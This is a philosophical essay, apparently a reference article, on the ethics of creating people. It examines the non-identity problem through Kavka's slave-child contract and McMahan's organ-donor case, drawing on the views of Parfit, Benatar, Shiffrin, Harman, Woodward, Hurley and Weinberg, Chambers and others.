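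Their reply relies on our judgment about the boy, and few moral judgments are firmer. The idea of the debt is also wrong because people normally incur debts by agreeing to them, and the boy agreed to nothing. Even a real debt does not entitle the creditor to the debtor's life. Bradley and Saad also quote Schwitzgebel's example of someone who once helped a colleague get a large pay rise. That person cannot cite the favour to justify punching her in the nose, even if the rise did her more good than the punch does harm.

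Ana and Vijay have a slightly better excuse than the patients in the organ donor case. Their son needs their money, so they cannot spare him without giving up the boat. To condemn them, we may need to assume that parents must support their children. The donor at 20 only needs the patients to leave him alone. They owe any stranger that much, so his complaint does not depend on a theory of what creators in particular owe the beings they make.

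The steer is a harder case, and McMahan's work on killing suggests one reason why. He thinks that how much an individual's future matters to it now depends partly on psychological connections over time, such as lasting memories and desires. A person has more of these connections to himself a month ago than a dog does. If a steer is like the dog in this respect, it may lose less by dying than a person would, even if the years ahead would have been just as pleasant. This might make the rancher's act less serious, but it would not show that the steer owed him its life.

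### Optional acts that bring duties

The patients could permissibly have created nobody. Instead, they created someone and gave him twenty good years, and we condemn them for it. It is still puzzling how doing more for someone can be wrong when doing nothing would have been permissible.

Parfit gave an example with this structure in his 1982 reply to Kavka. A stranger is about to lose both arms. A bystander can save one arm or both, and either would require the same great sacrifice from him. Because the sacrifice is great, he is permitted to do nothing. But if he makes the sacrifice, it would be wrong to save only one arm, even though that would be much better for the stranger than doing nothing.

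So an optional act can bring a duty with it, and someone who breaks that duty can act wrongly even if he leaves the other person better off than if he had never got involved. In the organ donor case, creating nobody corresponds to saving neither arm, Short Life to saving one, and Long Life to saving both.

However, the bystander can save the second arm without any further sacrifice, whereas the patients may die if they let the donor live. To condemn the patients, we must add that people may not kill an innocent man to save themselves. Most of us accept this principle when the man is a stranger, though some would make an exception if enough lives were at stake. Parfit's example doesn't establish the principle, but it does remove the appearance of paradox.

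McMahan considers a mother who might resist the comparison. She dislikes swallowing pills, so she conceives at once instead of first taking folic acid for a few months, and her daughter has spina bifida. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, who would not have had the condition. The daughter's life is well worth living. The mother argues that she was free to have no child, and that she cannot have acted wrongly by instead doing something that was good for her daughter.

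One answer is that she was free to have no child, but if she had one, she was required to have the better-off child when she could do so without sacrifice. McMahan finds this hard to support by comparison with ordinary benefits. We might be able to give a large benefit to one stranger or a small benefit to another, without burdening anyone. If we are required to give the large one, then surely we may not withhold both. Yet most people think it permissible to have no child even when having one would burden nobody. Parfit's bystander may do nothing only because helping requires so great a sacrifice, so his case cannot explain why we may have no child when no sacrifice is involved. McMahan admits that he remains deeply perplexed.

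The organ donor case does not depend on solving that problem. The mother chose between two different children, so her daughter could not have been the healthy one. The patients' victim is a single man who could have lived either twenty years or eighty, just as Parfit's stranger could have kept either one arm or both.

### If the rule means that the donor never lives

If everyone obeys a rule against creating people and then sacrificing them, the patients will choose not to have the donor rather than have him and let him live to 80. It seems perverse to protect donors with a rule that ensures there are none, and at 19 the donor might be thankful that his creators ignored it.

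A similar worry is more serious in the case of Parfit's bystander. If we tell him that he must save both arms or neither, he may resent the demand and walk away. The stranger, an actual person, would then lose both arms instead of one because of the rule. If the patients decide not to have a donor, by contrast, nobody is deprived of the twenty years that the donor would have enjoyed. As McMahan puts it, an act that only prevents someone from existing need not be worse for any actual person. Only the patients lose by the rule, unless the good in a possible life is itself a reason to create it, which depends on how much weight we give to the benefits of being caused to exist.

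The donor's gratitude also doesn't show that the rule is mistaken. At 19 he can consistently be glad that the patients arranged his conception and want someone to stop them from killing him the following year, because these are different acts. Someone whose parents met as refugees may be glad to be alive without thinking the war that displaced them was justified.

A law could also forbid the killing without mentioning conception. Patients who expected a court to enforce it would presumably not pay to have a donor conceived, but it would give an existing donor another sixty years of life. If a judge let the surgeons operate for fear that nobody would otherwise conceive another such child, she would be sacrificing a living man so that other people could come into existence and also die at 20.

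## Can the good in a created life cancel the harm its creator plans?

The donor's twenty happy years are surely worth something, even though nobody would have missed them if the patients had not arranged his conception. The patients treat those years as an answer to any complaint about their plan. Whether they are right depends on what kind of benefit coming into existence is and which harms it can offset.

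### Good for someone without being better for them

If coming into existence was better for the donor, then never existing would have been worse for him. But if he had never existed, there would have been no donor for it to be worse for. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People’s Lives*, accepts this reasoning and defends the weaker claim that coming into existence can be good for someone if the good things in the person's life more than make up for the bad ones. The weaker claim implies nothing about how the person would have fared otherwise.

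He calls this kind of good an existential benefit, which someone receives through an act without which they would never have existed. An existential harm is something bad that comes to someone through such an act. Ordinary benefits and harms go to people who exist, or will exist, whatever the agent does.

The same event can be an ordinary benefit or harm relative to one act and an existential one relative to another. If a friend gives a man a present, it is an ordinary benefit relative to the friend's act and an existential benefit relative to the decision of the man's parents to conceive him. Slavery is an ordinary harm relative to the acts of the owner who keeps the slave child, and an existential harm relative to the couple's decision to conceive the child. The theory of existential benefits therefore cannot excuse the owner, though it might excuse the couple.

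Some philosophers attribute everything in a life to the act that created it, while others attribute only part. McMahan imagines that his mother's doctor negligently prescribed her a fertility drug, which led to his being conceived with a painful congenital condition. On the narrower view, the doctor is responsible for the condition but not for a toe that McMahan stubs decades later. Kavka's couple do better on the wider view, because they get credit for every pleasure the child has. On the narrower view, they lose most of that credit but are still responsible for the slavery, since they signed a contract for it.

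One existential benefit can also be better or worse for someone than another, if the creator could create the same person in more than one way. In an example that McMahan calls Same Possible Person, an agent can cause a person, P, to exist and live to 80, cause P to exist and live to 60, or cause nobody to exist. Either life would be well worth living, so either would be good for P, though neither would be better for P than never existing. But living to 80 would be better for P than living to 60. If the agent chooses the shorter life, P can complain that the agent chose the worse of two lives for him, even though he gets sixty good years.

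In a companion case, the agent can create one person who will live to 80, a different person who will live to 60, or nobody. If the agent creates the shorter-lived person, that person can say only that the choice was good for him. This agent and the one who gave P the shorter life both passed up twenty good years, but McMahan finds it plausible that P's creator did something worse. He doesn't think it was as bad as killing a man of 60 who would have lived to 80, because P's creator could also have created nobody.

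McMahan thinks choices like Same Possible Person are rare, because changing the conditions of conception usually produces a different person. But Kavka's couple and the patients both have such a choice, since the slavery and the surgery come after conception.

### What the good in a life can do

In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan (2009) distinguishes two ways the good in a possible life could matter. The good has reason-giving weight if it gives us a reason to create the person. It has canceling weight if it offsets the bad things in the same life, so that they no longer count against creating the person. Suppose a life would contain 100 units of good and 40 of bad. If the good has full canceling weight, 40 units of it offset the bad. The other 60 give us a reason to create the person only if the good also has reason-giving weight.

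Most people seem to accept that the good in a life has canceling weight but not reason-giving weight. They think a couple who expect to have a happy child may have one but have no moral reason to do so for the child's sake. Yet every child will fall ill, get hurt and grieve. If a life of agony is a strong reason not to create someone, lesser suffering should be a weaker reason. Unless the good in the child's life offsets that suffering, parents can justify having a child only by the benefits to themselves and others. Procreation would then be, as McMahan puts it, "a prima facie objectionable, essentially selfish activity".

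He finds it arbitrary to say that the good in a life can cancel harm but cannot give us a reason to create that life. If we must choose between creating someone who will live to 80 and someone who will live to 60, the extra twenty years seem to be a reason to choose the first. That reason cannot come from canceling harm, because the first sixty years already offset the bad in either life. So the good in a life must have some reason-giving weight, at least in choices between two possible people.

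If the good in a possible life gives us a reason to create a better-off person instead of a worse-off one, it would be odd if it gave us no reason to create that person instead of nobody. An agent could then acquire a reason to choose the better life just by deciding, on a whim, to create someone. Jonathan Glover remarked that a policy of picking the best apples does not commit anyone to picking as many as possible. McMahan agrees, but points out that someone with no reason to pick apples would have no reason to pick better ones.

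But the reason to create a happy person seems fairly weak. Suppose we can either create someone who will live to 60 or save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80. Each option provides sixty good years, and McMahan assumes that everyone would choose to save the 20-year-old. If existential benefits gave us half as much reason to act as ordinary ones, our reason to create a person with sixty good years ahead would be only as strong as our reason to give an existing person thirty more.

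So Kavka's couple may be right that the child's good life counts slightly in favor of conceiving it. But a free child would presumably have a better life, which counts more strongly in favor of having a child without selling it.

### Benatar's denial

The philosopher David Benatar denies that existential benefits have even canceling weight. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If a couple have no child, nobody is deprived of the pleasures the child would have had. Benatar infers that those pleasures cannot justify the pains that would come with them. On his view, a single bad thing in an otherwise wonderful life counts decisively against creating that life, unless benefits to other people outweigh the harm.

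McMahan objects that the absence of those pleasures would in one sense deprive someone, because an existing person would be worse off if her life contained the same pains and none of the pleasures. He doesn't press the point, since Benatar is comparing existence with never existing. McMahan instead asks us to imagine that we can give effective birth control to only one of two couples, and that the other couple will have a child.

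Because of the first couple's genes, any child they have will live for about two years in unremitting pain, with almost no satisfying experiences. The second couple's child would very probably live happily for at least eighty years, but would suffer slightly more harm in total than the first couple's child, say 101 units rather than 100. If only harm counts, we should give the birth control to the second couple, preventing the long and happy life and leaving the first couple to have a child who will live in agony. McMahan doubts that even Benatar can accept this.

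Benatar might reply that we should not just add up harms, because two years of agony are worse than a slightly larger total of harm spread over eighty years. This would let him give the birth control to the first couple. But suppose that the second child would have the same scattered harms and no pleasures. On Benatar's view, creating this bleak life would be no worse for the child than creating the happy one, because his view gives the pleasures no weight. It is very hard to believe that the pleasures make no difference.

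Benatar's reason for treating pleasure and pain differently also has a problem. He says that if someone who would have been happy never exists, we don't regret it for her sake. McMahan replies that we can't be relieved for the sake of someone who would have been miserable either, because in both cases there is nobody to feel regret or relief for.

The philosopher Christopher Belshaw goes further than Benatar. In *A Response to McMahan*, Belshaw (2024) says that the bad parts of a life give reasons against starting it, the good parts give no reasons for starting it, and we should end lives that have already started. He applies the last conclusion to beings who cannot yet want to go on living, such as babies, though he allows that other people's interests can override it. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) argues that if an infant feels a pain and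 then a greater pleasure an hour later, the pleasure is some compensation for the pain, even if the infant never wanted it in advance.

McMahan puts a limit on this kind of compensation. He thinks a pleasure at 30 cannot make up for a pain in infancy, because the infant has so little psychological connection to the adult that they are almost like different people. The slave child goes to its owner at birth, so it could have a wretched infancy and find comfort only in middle age. Its life could then be worth living overall, even though the comfort would not make up for the early misery.

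### Harm as part of the plan

The good in a life may offset the ordinary troubles that come with it, but the creators in Kavka's and McMahan's cases want it to offset a harm they planned.

McMahan considers an agent who can benefit someone only by deliberately causing him an equal harm, so that the person would be indifferent between having both and having neither. Most people think it would be wrong to do this without his consent. But arguably the agent may permissibly provide the same benefit if he merely foresees the same harm as a side effect. A benefit therefore seems to do less to cancel a harm when the agent intends the harm as a means than when he merely foresees it.

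If this also applies to creating people, it distinguishes Kavka's couple from ordinary parents. Ordinary parents foresee that their child will sometimes be ill, but they don't intend it. The couple intend to hand their child over as a slave, because that is what the wealthy man is paying for. Their case is weaker than that of the agent in McMahan's example, who causes the harm to benefit the person he harms.

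Even with a discount, the contract could be acceptable if the child's life contained enough good. Suppose that good things count at half their value against intended harm, and that the slavery in a child's life amounts to 60 units of harm. If the rest of the life contains 100 units of good, these count as 50 and do not offset the slavery. If it contains 150, they count as 75 and do. A sufficiently generous master could therefore make the contract acceptable, which most of us would deny.

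Like critical-level utilitarianism, the discount may lead to the sadistic conclusion, because it can imply that it is wrong to create people whose lives are only modestly worth living. McMahan acknowledges that his own view may have this implication, but thinks there are arguments for avoiding it.

The discount helps even less with the organ donor. McMahan holds that death is bad mainly because it prevents someone from having further goods, not in itself. The donor dies under anaesthetic after twenty happy years, so his life contains hardly any planned suffering for the good to offset. If we only weigh the good in his life against the bad, he may do better than many people who live to 80 but suffer a good deal. We see what is wrong only when we compare his twenty years with the eighty he could have had.

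It seems to me more plausible that a good can cancel a harm only if the harm was necessary to achieve the good. A surgeon who has to amputate a patient's leg to save her life can justify the amputation by her survival. If he could have saved her without amputating, but took the leg because a colleague wanted one to dissect, her survival does not excuse him, however many good years she has left.

This fits McMahan's reason for introducing canceling weight, which is to explain why the inevitable harms in a life do not make it wrong to have children. When he calls existential benefits noncomparative, he is setting aside cases in which the same person could have existed without the harm. The slave child and the organ donor are both cases of this kind.

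### Gold from the sky

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin denies that benefits and harms simply offset each other. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she divides benefits into those that prevent or remove a harm and pure benefits, which only make someone better off. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to drag him out of danger, because the rescue saves him from something worse. Shiffrin argues that we may not impose such a harm without consent to give someone a pure benefit.

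Shiffrin's example is a wealthy man who wants to enrich the already comfortable people of a neighboring island. He cannot land there or ask whether they want his help, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth millions. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad of the gold and may even agree that he is better off overall. She thinks the wealthy man is still accountable for the broken arm.

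Her argument about procreation then goes roughly as follows.

1. It is wrong to impose a significant harm on someone without their consent merely to give them a pure benefit.
2. Nobody suffers a harm by not coming into existence, so existence is at most a pure benefit.
3. Someone who does not yet exist cannot consent.
4. So creators cannot justify the harms they impose on a child simply by pointing to the good in its life.

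This reasoning gives a clear objection to the slave-child contract. The couple impose slavery on someone who cannot consent, and their best defense is that the child also receives a pure benefit. The objection also explains why the grown slave has a claim to the $50,000. The islander can ask the man who dropped the gold to pay for his broken arm, and the slave has much the same claim against his parents.

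The organ donor's surgery prevents a greater harm, since several patients would otherwise die, but it doesn't benefit the donor, whereas the rescuer breaks a man's arm for that man's own good. Nobody could ask the donor for his consent before his conception, but the surgeons could ask him when he is 20, and they operate while he is asleep because they know he would refuse.

### Harman's bad states

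Elizabeth Harman also accepts noncomparative harm. She holds that causing someone to be in a bad state harms them, so the couple harm the slave child if they cause it to suffer in slavery. She does not conclude that every such harm is wrong, but she thinks a greater benefit may fail to justify one, particularly when the agent could have provided similar benefits without a similar harm. The couple could have conceived the same child without selling it, so the pleasures in its life do not justify the slavery.

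Death is harder for this kind of account to explain. McMahan points out that if harm consists entirely in bad states, painlessly killing someone does not harm them. Harman can avoid this by counting early death as a harm in its own right, which gives the donor a complaint. But a death is early only by comparison with a longer life. McMahan suspects that we need both comparative and noncomparative harm. This seems right for our two cases, because the slave's suffering is bad whatever the alternative was, while the donor's painless death is bad because he loses the life he would otherwise have had.

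The following table applies each view to the decision to conceive, assuming that the creators will carry out their plan.

| View | Slave child | Organ donor | Ordinary happy child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benatar: the good in a life cancels no harm | Wrong | Wrong, unless saving the patients outweighs the harm | Wrong, unless benefits to others outweigh the harm |
| The good in a life fully cancels any harm in it | No objection | No objection | No objection |
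| The good in a life cancels planned harm at a discount | Wrong, unless the life is very good | Little or no objection | No objection |
| Shiffrin: a pure benefit does not justify harm without consent | Wrongs the child | Wrongs the donor | Morally questionable |
| Harman: causing a bad state is a harm | Unjustified harm | Unjustified harm, if early death counts | Harm that the benefits usually justify |

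Benatar's view condemns the slave contract, but his reasons don't distinguish it very well from ordinary parenthood. On his view, conceiving the donor may even be easier to justify than having a child out of love, because the donor's organs will save several lives. Benatar could reply that dying at 20 is itself a great harm, but the donor's happiness before then would still do nothing to justify conceiving him.

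### Are ordinary parents guilty too?

The main objection to Shiffrin and Harman is that their arguments seem to make all procreation suspect. Every child will suffer pain and loss, and parents cannot ask for the child's consent beforehand. If dropping the gold wrongs the islander whose arm it breaks, then conceiving a child who will one day break an arm seems wrong too.

Shiffrin partly accepts this. She thinks procreation is more morally hazardous than we usually suppose and that parents may owe their children something for the burdens of life, but she does not say that people must stop having children. Her conclusion is less alarming than Benatar's. Most parents already think they owe their children a great deal, though few would call it compensation.

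One could also reject the strict rule about pure benefits. Parents sometimes make a reluctant child wear braces only for a nicer smile, and they hardly seem to wrong the child if the discomfort is slight and the child will be pleased later. On the more moderate view that McMahan describes, an unconsented harm is permissible if the benefit to the same person is significantly greater. A long and happy life would easily meet this condition, but so would the life of a sufficiently pampered slave. This reply therefore defends ordinary parents but also gives the slave child's parents a defense.

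Others might say that the gold example is misleading because the wealthy man disrupts lives the islanders already have, whereas parents disrupt nothing when they conceive a child. But Kavka's couple don't disrupt an existing life either, and this reply is the argument from existence again.

A better test is whether the creator could have left out the harm. Ordinary parents cannot give a child a human life without any illness or grief, so the good in its life can offset these harms. Kavka's couple could have had the same child without selling it, and the patients could have let the donor live, so the good in those lives cannot offset the harm. Likewise, parents who beat their child cannot offset the beatings with happy holidays. We therefore don't have to condemn all procreation to say that a good life doesn't excuse the slave contract.

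Some planned harms are unavoidable, though. Suppose a scientist who studies pain pays a couple to conceive because any child of theirs will have an incurable condition that hurts for an hour a day. The couple will bring the child up kindly, and its life will be well worth living. Nobody could have given this child a life without the pain, so the good in its life can offset the pain. The same is true when a couple simply want a child and can only have one with this condition.

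But the scientist wants the child to be in pain. If the child's life is barely worth living, McMahan's discount for intended harm may explain what is wrong with the plan. If the good in the child's life outweighs the pain even after the discount, many of us would still object to creating a child for the sake of its pain, and that objection is hard to base on harm.

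## Can a creator wrong a being without harming it?

The scientist who studies pain can deny that he harmed the child, because its pain was unavoidable and the rest of its life more than makes up for it. If he wrongs the child anyway, then it is possible to wrong someone without harming them, and step 4 of the argument from existence is false.

Step 4 is doubtful even when nobody's existence is at stake. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, describe a man who touches a sleeping woman in ways he has no right to. She sleeps through it and never finds out, so her life goes no worse, but he has wronged her. However, the woman already existed when he touched her, while Kavka's couple sign their contract before there is a child. We therefore need a further argument to show that conceiving a child under the contract can wrong it.

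### Rights and the refused passenger

In 1986 the philosopher James Woodward argued that a creator can wrong a being without harming it. On his view, people have a number of specific rights that we cannot merge into a single interest in being as well off as possible. He imagines an airline that refuses, out of racism, to sell a black woman a ticket. The plane crashes and everyone dies. The refusal saves her life, but the airline has still violated her rights. Hurley and Weinberg add that the airline would be liable for the humiliation and distress it caused her.

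Kavka's couple know that the arrangement will give the child a life, whereas the airline did not know about the crash. But even an intended benefit does not always excuse an act. In an example that Hurley and Weinberg adapt from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a plastic surgeon anaesthetises a sleeping woman and operates on her solely to improve her looks. She agrees afterwards that she looks better, but he still had no right to operate on her.

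A slave has a right not to be anyone's property. The owner violates this right every day, and the couple violate it when they hand the baby over. It is less obvious which right they violate by conceiving the child, since nobody exists at that moment to have the right. Woodward answers that we should not create rights that we know someone will violate.

It is plausible that we can wrong someone by giving them a right that we are going to violate. Suppose a man promises to visit his aunt at Christmas, knowing that he will be abroad. She looks forward to the visit for months, and enjoys this more than she minds the disappointment on the day. She had no right to a visit until he promised one, and the promise did her more good than harm, but he has wronged her. The comparison is imperfect, because the aunt existed before the promise, but the couple's plan likewise gives the child a right to its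 freedom and ensures that it will have none.

Woodward's claim needs a limit, though. Parents know when they conceive a child that someone will almost certainly lie to it, hit it or steal from it. If it were always wrong to create rights that one knows someone will violate, hardly anyone could permissibly have children. The enslaved couple would also be acting wrongly, because they know their owner will keep their child as a slave. A sensible limit is that creators are responsible only for the violations they commit or arrange. The couple with the yacht arrange the slavery and the patients arrange the killing, but the enslaved parents do not arrange their child's slavery.

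Even so, rights do not explain what is wrong with the scientist's plan. The pain comes from the child's genes, and nobody inflicts it. If everyone had a right not to be conceived with such a condition, a couple who simply want a child, and can have one only with the condition, would violate that right too.

### Would the slave waive his right?

Parfit had considered rights before Woodward wrote, and thought they would not help. He imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now, although a child she had later would get a better start in life. Parfit argued that if her son has a right to a good start, he will waive it because he is glad to be alive.

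Woodward replied with the case of Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived a Nazi concentration camp. The Nazis violated Frankl's rights, even if he might have thought himself better off for the insights he gained there. Parfit answered that a person's rights depend partly on her interests. When a surgeon amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life, the patient would surely consent if she could, and nobody thinks that the surgeon violates her rights. Someone with a life worth living would just as surely consent to having been conceived. Parfit later suggested a stricter test in *On What Matters*, which is to treat people who cannot consent at the time only in ways that they will later be glad of.

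Nobody can waive a right before being conceived. At most we can guess what the child would agree to, and guessing is often not enough. Hurley and Weinberg give the example of someone who redecorates your living room while you are out of reach in the Himalayas. Even if he chooses exactly what you would have chosen, he should have waited for you to come home. Nobody can ask a child before conceiving him, so Parfit has some excuse for guessing whether the child would agree to be conceived. But the wealthy man could bring the child up in freedom and ask him at 20 whether he would like to be a slave.

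Suppose instead that the slave is now 30 and glad to be alive. Parfit himself noted that people can regret one part of their history without regretting the whole. For example, people who will die young because of an earlier generation's risky policy will regret that they die young, but not that they were born. The slave can likewise be glad that his parents conceived him and bitterly regret that they sold him. By being glad to be alive, he waives at most any complaint about his conception.

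It might not waive even that right, because someone normally has to do something to waive a right, as a lender does when he tells a friend to forget about a loan. A lender who is merely cheerful about the loan can still ask for his money back.

The slave might go further and sign a statement waiving his right to freedom. Hurley and Weinberg point out that consent does not excuse an act if the person is not competent to give it, or if harsh circumstances have left him too vulnerable to refuse. A slave is about as vulnerable as anyone can be, so his owner would have to free him and ask again. Even then, a free man who gave up all his future freedom could not later change his mind, which is a good reason not to hold him to the waiver.

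Hurley and Weinberg also compare the choice between a flawed life and no life at all to a robber's demand, and they credit Kavka with the point that agreement under coercion does not make a bargain fair. The comparison seems too strong, because a robber threatens someone who has something to lose, while a couple who decide against having a child threaten nobody. The owner's power over the slave is a better reason to distrust the slave's signature.

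A waiver is even less help to the patients. Their surgeons cannot get one from the donor before the operation, because he wants to live, or afterwards, because he is dead. They kill him to save other people, whereas Parfit's surgeon removes a patient's arm to save that same patient's life. A waiver is likely only if the donor has the inherited condition and will die at 20 anyway. The surgeons could then ask him at 19 whether they may use his organs after his death, and a generous man might well agree.

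Hurley and Weinberg also turn Parfit's own view against him. Parfit accepts that the girl's son can be glad to exist and still judge that it would have been better if his mother had waited. If gladness does not cancel that impersonal judgement, they argue, it should not cancel the son's personal complaint either. Parfit can fairly reply that the son can waive his own rights but not the impersonal judgement, just as he could not excuse his mother for polluting a river. This reply does not answer the simpler objection that being glad is not the same as waiving a right.

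### Complaints that belong to the child

Hurley and Weinberg trace Parfit's difficulty to the two kinds of reason he recognised, which concern how good an outcome is overall and how good it is for a particular person. Neither kind gives the slave child grounds for complaint, because its life is worth living and it would not otherwise exist.

Hurley and Weinberg add a kind of reason that the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls second-personal, because it rests on a claim that one person can address directly to another. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could tell him that there is needless pain in the world that he is well placed to relieve. But you can also demand that he get off because it is your foot. In Hurley and Weinberg's view, we wrong people when we violate such claims, whether or not we leave them worse off.

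This explains why the escaped slave has a complaint against his parents in particular, which Kavka's idea of a restricted life left unclear. It also covers creators who do not want the slavery for its own sake. Hurley and Weinberg hold that we treat someone as a mere thing if we disregard their claims while pursuing our own purposes, even when the violation is only a side effect.

They find a similar structure in negligence law. A company that carelessly pollutes drinking water is liable to the people who fall ill, including those born after the spill, and Hurley and Weinberg think it would still be liable if the victims owed their existence to its activities. The law supports their view less than this suggests, because most courts have rejected wrongful life suits, in which the child does owe its existence to the negligence.

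Hurley and Weinberg also rely on a case of their own, in which Smith has a serious disease that he will soon be unable to pass on. Instead of waiting, he sleeps with Jones without telling her about the disease, and infects both her and the child she conceives. If he had waited, any child of theirs would have been a different one. Hurley and Weinberg hold that Smith wrongs Jones and the child in the same way, by putting his own gratification ahead of their claims. But anyone who accepts the argument from existence will deny that the two wrongs are the same, because Jones had her health to lose and this child never did. The case makes it intuitive that the child has a complaint. Parfit shared that intuition but doubted that anyone could justify it.

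For a justification, Hurley and Weinberg turn to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that we must treat people only in ways allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The slave has an excellent reason to reject a principle that lets people conceive children to sell them as slaves. He has this reason even though, as a defender of the couple will say, he would not exist if everybody had rejected the principle. He is judging a rule for people to live by, and he can think the rule terrible while being glad he was born. The donor can even more easily reject a principle that lets patients kill anyone whose conception they paid for.

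Which claims future people have is still an open question. Hurley and Weinberg set no standard of care for creators, though they expect it to depend partly on whether a creator could easily have done better and whether she considered the child's claims with respect. The open question hardly matters for the slave and the donor, because any plausible list of claims will include claims not to be enslaved or killed. It matters a great deal in the pleasure pill case, where the parent who takes the pill wrongs the child only if the child has a claim not to be conceived with a mild handicap.

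Before she came to favour this approach, Weinberg argued against Woodward's solution in *Identifying and Dissolving the Non-Identity Problem* (2008). She held that the problem remained unsolved when posed in terms of the particular people procreation affects.

### What the people responsible for a child owe it

Rahul Kumar, another contractualist, also holds that whether we wrong someone does not depend on how they end up. In *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003), he argues that we wrong people when we fail to treat them as they are entitled to expect. He proposes that people responsible for a dependent must not let her suffer a serious harm, disability or loss of happiness that they could have prevented without undue burden. On his view, parents who fail to use available screening for a genetic disease wrong their child by exposing it to an avoidable risk, even if the child turns out to be healthy.

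Hurley and Weinberg object that the risk was not avoidable for that child, since screening would have led the parents to have a different one. They also think Kumar's principle reintroduces the child's wellbeing as the measure of the wrong. The first objection is a serious difficulty for Kumar's screening case, but not for the slave child or the organ donor, because the couple could have had the same child without selling it and the patients could have let the donor live. So Kumar's principle works better for Kavka's and McMahan's cases than for the kind he designed it for.

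David Wasserman (2005) bases the child's complaint on its relationship with its parents. He thinks that parenthood comes with duties, and that prospective parents must have suitable reasons for having a child. These need not be selfless, but they should concern the child's own good and the prospect of a close and respectful relationship with it. The enslaved couple may have such reasons, but the couple with the yacht do not. Wasserman can therefore condemn only the couple with the yacht, without treating the enslaved couple's child as an evil that their wish for a family must outweigh.

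The couple with the yacht could reply that they never meant to be parents. Surrogate mothers also agree in advance to hand over a baby at birth, and many people see nothing wrong with that. David Archard argues that someone who causes a child to exist must ensure that somebody acts as its parent, but need not take on that role personally. By that standard, a surrogate who hands the baby to a loving family has met her duty. The couple have not, because they hand their child to a man who wants a slave.

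The organ donor case is harder for a theory of parental duties to explain. The patients are not his parents, and the family that raises him does everything parents should. Parental duties aren't needed to explain why the surgery is wrong, since killing him would wrong him even if the patients were strangers. But if the patients also wronged him by arranging his conception, they must have had duties to him that did not come from being his parents.

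### How the creator decides

K. Lindsey Chambers offers a basis for such duties in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (2025). She begins with people who hope to have children and ask whether they are mature enough, whether they can afford a child and who would help look after it. They ask partly for themselves, but they also want to be ready for the child's sake. Parfit has to regard this second motive as confused, because waiting would do nothing for the child they would have now. Chambers thinks it makes good sense and that Kant's moral philosophy explains why.

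On her reading of Kant, a duty comes from the will of the person who has it, not from the person it is owed to, so a creator can have a duty to a child who does not exist yet. Someone who sets out to have a child aims to create a person, and adopting an aim commits her to the means. Creating a person, in Kant's sense, includes raising a child who can eventually make decisions and act on them. A creator who has not committed herself to this, or has never considered what it involves, wrongs the child she has. It makes no difference which sperm cell reached the egg, because she owes the duty to the child she set out to have, whoever that turns out to be.

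This does not mean that people must have as many children as they can. Chambers compares the value of persons to frugality, which limits how someone spends money without giving him the aim of making more. She does not claim to have solved the non-identity problem. The child still cannot look back and say that a different decision would have been better for it. But she argues that this need not trouble responsible people deciding whether to conceive.

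Chambers also thinks that the wrong does not depend on how things turn out. She imagines a young woman who has a child before she is ready, and a well-off relative who unexpectedly supports them both. The relative would not have helped if the woman had waited, so this child may be better off than a later one would have been. Chambers thinks the woman has still wronged her child, because good luck does not make up for how she decided. This view has the uncomfortable consequence that a couple who conceive on a careless impulse, and turn out to be devoted parents, have wronged their child too, though few children in that position would think so.

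Kavka's couple clearly fail Chambers's test. A slave can hardly direct his own life, so they set out to make a person and prevent him from living as one. They might answer that their plan was consistent, because they never had a person in mind, only a baby they could sell, and they took every step needed to get one. The best reply is that they were making a person whatever they had in mind, and Kant held that creators may not destroy a person or abandon him to chance as they might an object. That seems right, but it depends on the child being a person rather than on any inconsistency in the couple's plan.

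The organ donor is a success by Chambers's standard for making a person, because he has had a good upbringing and makes his own decisions. The patients act wrongly because they mean to destroy the person they have helped to make. Not being his parents does not excuse them, because Chambers extends the duties of creation to everyone who knowingly takes part in it, including sperm donors and surrogates.

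Her account's implications for the enslaved couple are less clear. She requires creators not to hinder a child from becoming able to act for itself, and to be prepared to help it until it can, but they need not guarantee that it will succeed. Enslaved parents who teach their child as much as they can are not hindering it, but they may be unable to give it all the help it needs.

### Does a bad motive make the act wrong?

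Some philosophers look only at the creator's motives and character. Bramble (2021), in *The Defective Character Solution to the Non-identity Problem*, argues that when acts in non-identity cases are wrong, it is only because of why people do them. Such an act is wrong if it results from or reflects a morally dubious character trait. The couple who sell a child for a yacht are greedy and callous, and the patients are at least callous.

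Bramble's view also supports an objection to the scientist. The scientist and a couple who simply want a child might create exactly the same life, with the same unavoidable pain, but only the scientist wants the pain.

A common objection is that a bad motive reflects badly on the agent without making the act wrong. Hurley and Weinberg suggest that a surgeon who operates on unconscious patients only to improve her skills for profit may wrong them even if they benefit. This is hard to accept if a patient needs an amputation to survive. A colleague who knew the surgeon's motives would have no reason to stop her and good reason to help. The colleague should worry, though, that the surgeon might also operate on patients who do not need surgery.

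People can also have a child wrongly without a bad motive, or permissibly with one. Suppose a couple have a child only to stop a hated cousin from inheriting the family house, and then bring the child up well. They act out of spite, but few people would say that they should not have had the child. Suppose another couple sign Kavka's contract because they sincerely want to give someone a life worth living, and have no use for the money. They are not greedy, but they still should not sign. Bramble could answer that anyone who could sell a child must be callous. But if our only evidence of callousness is that they sold a child, it would be simpler to say that selling a child is wrong.

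Scanlon takes the more moderate view that an agent's reasons can sometimes affect whether an act is permissible, because they affect what the act means for the people involved. In the airline case, a clerk may turn a passenger away because the flight is full, but he insults her if he does it because she is black. Conceiving a child does not normally express anything to the child, though the child may later learn the reason and be hurt by it. The cousin's rival might shrug off the story of the house, but it would be much harder to shrug off learning that a scientist paid for your conception because he wanted you to be in pain.

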